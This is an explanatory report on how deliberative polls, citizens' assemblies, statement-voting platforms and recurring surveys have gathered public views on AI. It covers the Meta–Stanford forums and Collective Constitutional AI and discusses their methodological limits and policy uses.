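Some organisers also poll a control group that skips steps 2 to 4.

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer. Organisers choose members by lot, often adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex and education. Members then write and vote on recommendations. A citizens' jury works similarly but has fewer people.

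Online statement-voting lets people take part without meeting. On the platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software groups people who vote alike, and organisers look for statements that are popular in every group. Participants can raise a danger that the organisers never thought of, but in a deliberative poll they choose among options set in advance, a weakness that *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out.

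### A weekend of discussion about chatbots

On 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online deliberative polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that 1,545 people took part and another 1,108 were in the control groups. Participants discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, with arguments for and against each one. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts.

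Before and after the weekend, participants also said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots. For six of these statements, the table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Statement about chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They may give incorrect answers | 52.0 → 50.3 | 73.2 → 77.5 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 73.7 → 73.5 |
| They raise privacy concerns | 63.9 → 65.8 | 59.1 → 68.8 | 66.2 → 73.6 | 70.5 → 72.8 |
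| They will cost students the ability to think critically | 59.9 → 52.8 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 69.2 → 64.8 | 63.0 → 62.3 |
| They replicate biases in their training data | 47.7 → 50.6 | 56.2 → 60.1 | 52.6 → 63.9 | 57.3 → 69.0 |
| They increase the spread of fake news | 40.8 → 32.4 | 57.1 → 58.0 | 44.3 → 43.3 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| They will make people feel less lonely | 48.4 → 48.5 | 31.3 → 38.9 | 43.6 → 54.2 | 39.9 → 45.6 |

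Among the harms, bias had the largest increase, and in Germany and the United States it overtook the loss of critical thinking. Belief that chatbots spread fake news fell in Brazil and barely changed elsewhere. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in every country. These participants came to like AI more while becoming more aware of some of its faults, whereas people who read a one-sided article about AI's risks tend to think worse of AI in general.

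The eight statements measure what people believe about chatbots, and no one was asked which harm companies should prevent first. None of the statements was about job loss or loss of control, so the results can't show whether discussion changes the priority people give those threats. Chang and colleagues also compared participants with the control groups only on the proposals, so the changes in the table may be partly due to news during those weeks or to answering the same questions twice.

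One of the proposals shows how much that can matter. American participants became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and their average support fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That was 0.595 points more than the fall in the control group, so support there must also have fallen:

0.97 − 0.595 ≈ 0.38

About two-fifths of the fall therefore probably had nothing to do with the discussion.

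Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons with the control groups were statistically significant. If the weekend of discussion had changed nothing, about seven would have been significant by chance (144 × 0.05), so it clearly changed some opinions, though probably not all 30.

Even these comparisons are not quite randomised experiments. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussion took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from those who only complete a survey. In Germany, participants and controls already had statistically significant differences of opinion on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, whereas chance would produce about two.

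The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 40% to 60%, and the share of Americans rose from 34% to 50%. Half of the Americans still gave a wrong answer, or none, after a weekend on the subject. Because there were only two surveys, nobody knows whether the changes in opinion lasted longer than those that follow a news story.

### AI agents, a state law and local assemblies

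Stanford and Meta held another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Nearly 900 people in five countries took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, five more companies joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action.

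The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, found a similar preference when it surveyed more than a thousand people in many countries. In its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten said they would rather have a system that asks first, even if it works more slowly. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results aren't independent, because the project passed its findings to the organisers of the Stanford forum.

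It is harder to find out what the companies did with the results. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises what participants wanted and calls public consultation an important step but names no product or policy that Meta changed. After the 2023 forum, a Meta representative told the news site Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" and that it was still working out how best to use this kind of input.

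A deliberative poll can also examine a law. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's act on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists separate control groups for the country and the state. With 52 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 14 points, so the estimates for Coloradans, who live under the law, are less certain than the national ones.

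Most citizens' assemblies on AI have worked at a local or national level. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in health care and called for strong legislation, The Irish Times reported in *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents alongside a survey of 734 residents. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents discussed how their local government should use AI. They met over three weekends, for a combined total of more than 1,000 hours, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

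Groups this small can work through a subject thoroughly, but they can't measure public opinion precisely. If 5% of a population holds some view, about 13% of random groups of 40 will include nobody who holds it (0.95⁴⁰). The assemblies' published recommendations don't show whether members already agreed with them before they met.

An assembly can also stall before it begins. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

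### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project brought public input further into the building of a model than any of these forums did. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for their behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used a version of Polis to write an alternative constitution in 2023, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

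The researchers removed or merged duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, which left 275. To choose among those, they calculated a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had found two groups of people who voted alike, and the score multiplies the probability of agreement in each:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains 70% of the participants and group B the other 30%. If 98% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores 0.49. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, so only the second statement would have been included.

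The score stops a majority from overruling a minority, but it also removes most questions people disagree about. YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. If those were two Polis groups voting on a statement about extinction, the statement would score 0.27 and be removed. A developer who used this method to set alignment priorities would get uncontroversial ones, which aren't necessarily the most urgent.

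The organisers also admitted only people who had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because participants in a trial without that filter had given poor data. This excluded people whom the news had not yet reached. The organisers then removed statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity, so some public wishes about AI could not reach the model, however many people shared them.

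Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions. The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles from a public process, but it did not test whether the public would be satisfied with how the model behaved.

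OpenAI tried a simpler approach in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies, and the company compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements, postponed some and rejected others. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also acknowledges that people judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, which a deliberative poll would require.

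People can change their minds about a statement after discussing it. In Taiwan, the civic platform vTaiwan combined a Polis vote on AI governance with a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that after the discussion, 53.1% of participants had changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, the largest share for any statement. Some may have moved only slightly, but many participants did not have a settled opinion when they first voted.

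### Whether the briefing decides the outcome

A briefing is itself a form of media exposure. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath its arguments about extinction, more people lowered their estimates of the risk than raised them, so the space a briefing gives each side could easily influence what participants conclude. Organisers usually respond by asking outsiders to check the material. For the 2025 forum on agents, academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing, but some of them also sat on the expert panels and so could influence participants in both roles.

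Vetting can catch errors and obvious slant, but two briefings that pass may still lead to different results. Organisers could test this by writing two acceptable versions, perhaps one beginning with present harms and the other with loss of control, and giving each to a random half of the discussion groups. If the halves end up with different priorities, the final poll partly reflects the briefing.

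Such a test needs more people than an ordinary survey experiment, because members of a discussion group influence each other. With *m* people in each group, the number of participants has to grow by a factor of roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. With ten people per group and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would then take about 580 people for each briefing instead of 400. Meta's 2023 forum had fewer than 420 participants in any one country, so it could have detected only larger effects.

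### Who takes part and who sets the questions

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people to recruit for the 2023 forum. A third were interested, and 9% of those interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, sex and education, and say they generalise to each country's population. But the control groups also came from the interested third, so comparing the groups can't show how the other two-thirds would have reacted.

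The volunteers seem to have been unusually keen on the subject. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Seven months earlier, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to a Pew figure that Huang and colleagues cite.

Using AI to moderate a forum on AI risk could put off some of the people who are most worried about AI. Stanford's online platform makes large forums affordable by managing the queue of speakers, encouraging quiet participants and intervening when people are rude. But in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, and expected its quality to be lower. Their willingness also depended on their attitudes towards AI.

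Replacing participants with AI altogether works even worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes AI agents built from the survey records of participants in a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's original opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

Even a representative group stops resembling the public after a weekend with experts. Supporters of deliberative polling see this as the purpose, since they want to know what people would think if they had time to study an issue. But if a government acts on the result, voters who missed the briefing may reject a policy that the participants came to support, and the government will have to explain the reasons to them as well.

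The sponsor's control over the questions is probably a greater weakness than any of these. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, and the agenda covered how chatbots should talk to people. Participants could say whether a chatbot should discuss romance, but not whether Meta should spend more on preventing loss of control. One remedy is to let the public propose topics. PDIS, a Taiwanese government body that worked on digital participation, described an early exercise with OpenAI in which a survey of 1,000 Americans set the agenda for an online forum.

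Another remedy is to take the process away from the companies. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Connected by Data (2026), in its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposes a more modest "Citizens' Track" that would bring the findings of existing public dialogues into the United Nations' discussions. Independence from companies would protect the agenda, but it could also make the result easier for them to ignore.

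### Repeated surveys with a fixed list of threats

Deliberation is too slow and expensive to repeat every month, so it can't track how opinion changes as AI changes. A recurring survey can, if its questions stay the same. It should list the same threats each time, in random order, and ask about likelihood and concern separately before asking people to rank the threats. Each respondent should get one of several wordings at random.

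Suppose one version asks about "AI escaping human control" and another asks about "people being unable to switch AI off". The figures below are invented.

| Concerned about | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| AI escaping human control | 55% | 61% |
| People being unable to switch AI off | 45% | 51% |

Concern rose by 6 points between March and September with either wording, but it was 10 points higher with the first wording than with the second. A pollster who used only the first in March and only the second in September would have reported a fall of 4 points.

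The survey should also run often enough to separate a brief reaction from a lasting change. If a scandal raises concern by 12 points for just one month, a six-month average rises by only 2 points. A developer who follows the average will react slowly to a lasting change, but can check the monthly figures for early warning. Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans could be the first in such a series if the company repeated its list of 20 harms word for word.

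The closest thing to a recurring international survey is the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which asks people in about 70 countries topical questions every other month. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 87.4% of respondents feared children would become emotionally dependent on AI and 55% expected it to make good jobs harder to find. Because the topics vary from round to round, most of the answers show the range of public worries better than they show how those worries are changing.

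The project's published figures are also hard to reconcile. The index counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, counts six with more than 10,000. The review says Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings, including to shape their tests of AI models, but it doesn't identify a test that changed as a result. The project plans to start following the same people over time, which would make its results much more useful for detecting adoption.

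Some surveys include a short briefing. In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a US research group, told people about AI's benefits and several kinds of concern before asking for their views. A survey like this costs far less than a weekend forum and can reach people who would never attend one. Researchers can also easily randomise the briefing's wording. But respondents can't question an expert or hear how other people would be affected.

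### Uses in a safety policy or a law

The methods answer different questions, so a developer or legislature has little reason to choose only one.

| Method | Possible use in a developer's safety policy | Possible use in a law |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring survey | Shows which threats have worried people for months | Shows whether demand for regulation has lasted |
| Statement-voting | Finds overlooked harms and widely shared rules for model behaviour | Finds provisions that opposing groups both accept |
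| Deliberative poll | Tests how much delay or cost people accept for greater safety | Tests support for a draft after people hear the objections |
| Citizens' assembly | Recommends who should decide whether to release a risky model | Drafts recommendations for a legislature to answer |

A developer could ask the public in several ways when deciding how long to test a new model before release. A recurring survey might show steady concern about loss of control, and statement-voting might show that people also want protection for children. The developer could then hold a deliberative poll on whether to delay release by one month or six, giving participants outside researchers' estimates of how much each delay would reduce the danger. Participants would decide how much delay they would accept for more safety, without having to guess how likely a disaster is.

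The Collective Intelligence Project has built a system called Weval for turning what people say they want into tests that developers can run on their models. For example, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI, which led to 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. A company could promise in its safety policy that a model must reach a certain score before release. Outsiders could then check whether it had kept that promise, which they can't do when a company says only that public input has informed its thinking.

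A sponsor should commit itself before it knows the result, for example by publishing the question, the options and the decision that the answer will affect, and by promising to reply to each recommendation by a fixed date. OpenAI's practice of sorting proposals into adopted, postponed and rejected is a start, though the company made those decisions internally. A legislature can go further and require a minister to answer an assembly's recommendations in public, so that a minister who ignores them must at least explain why.
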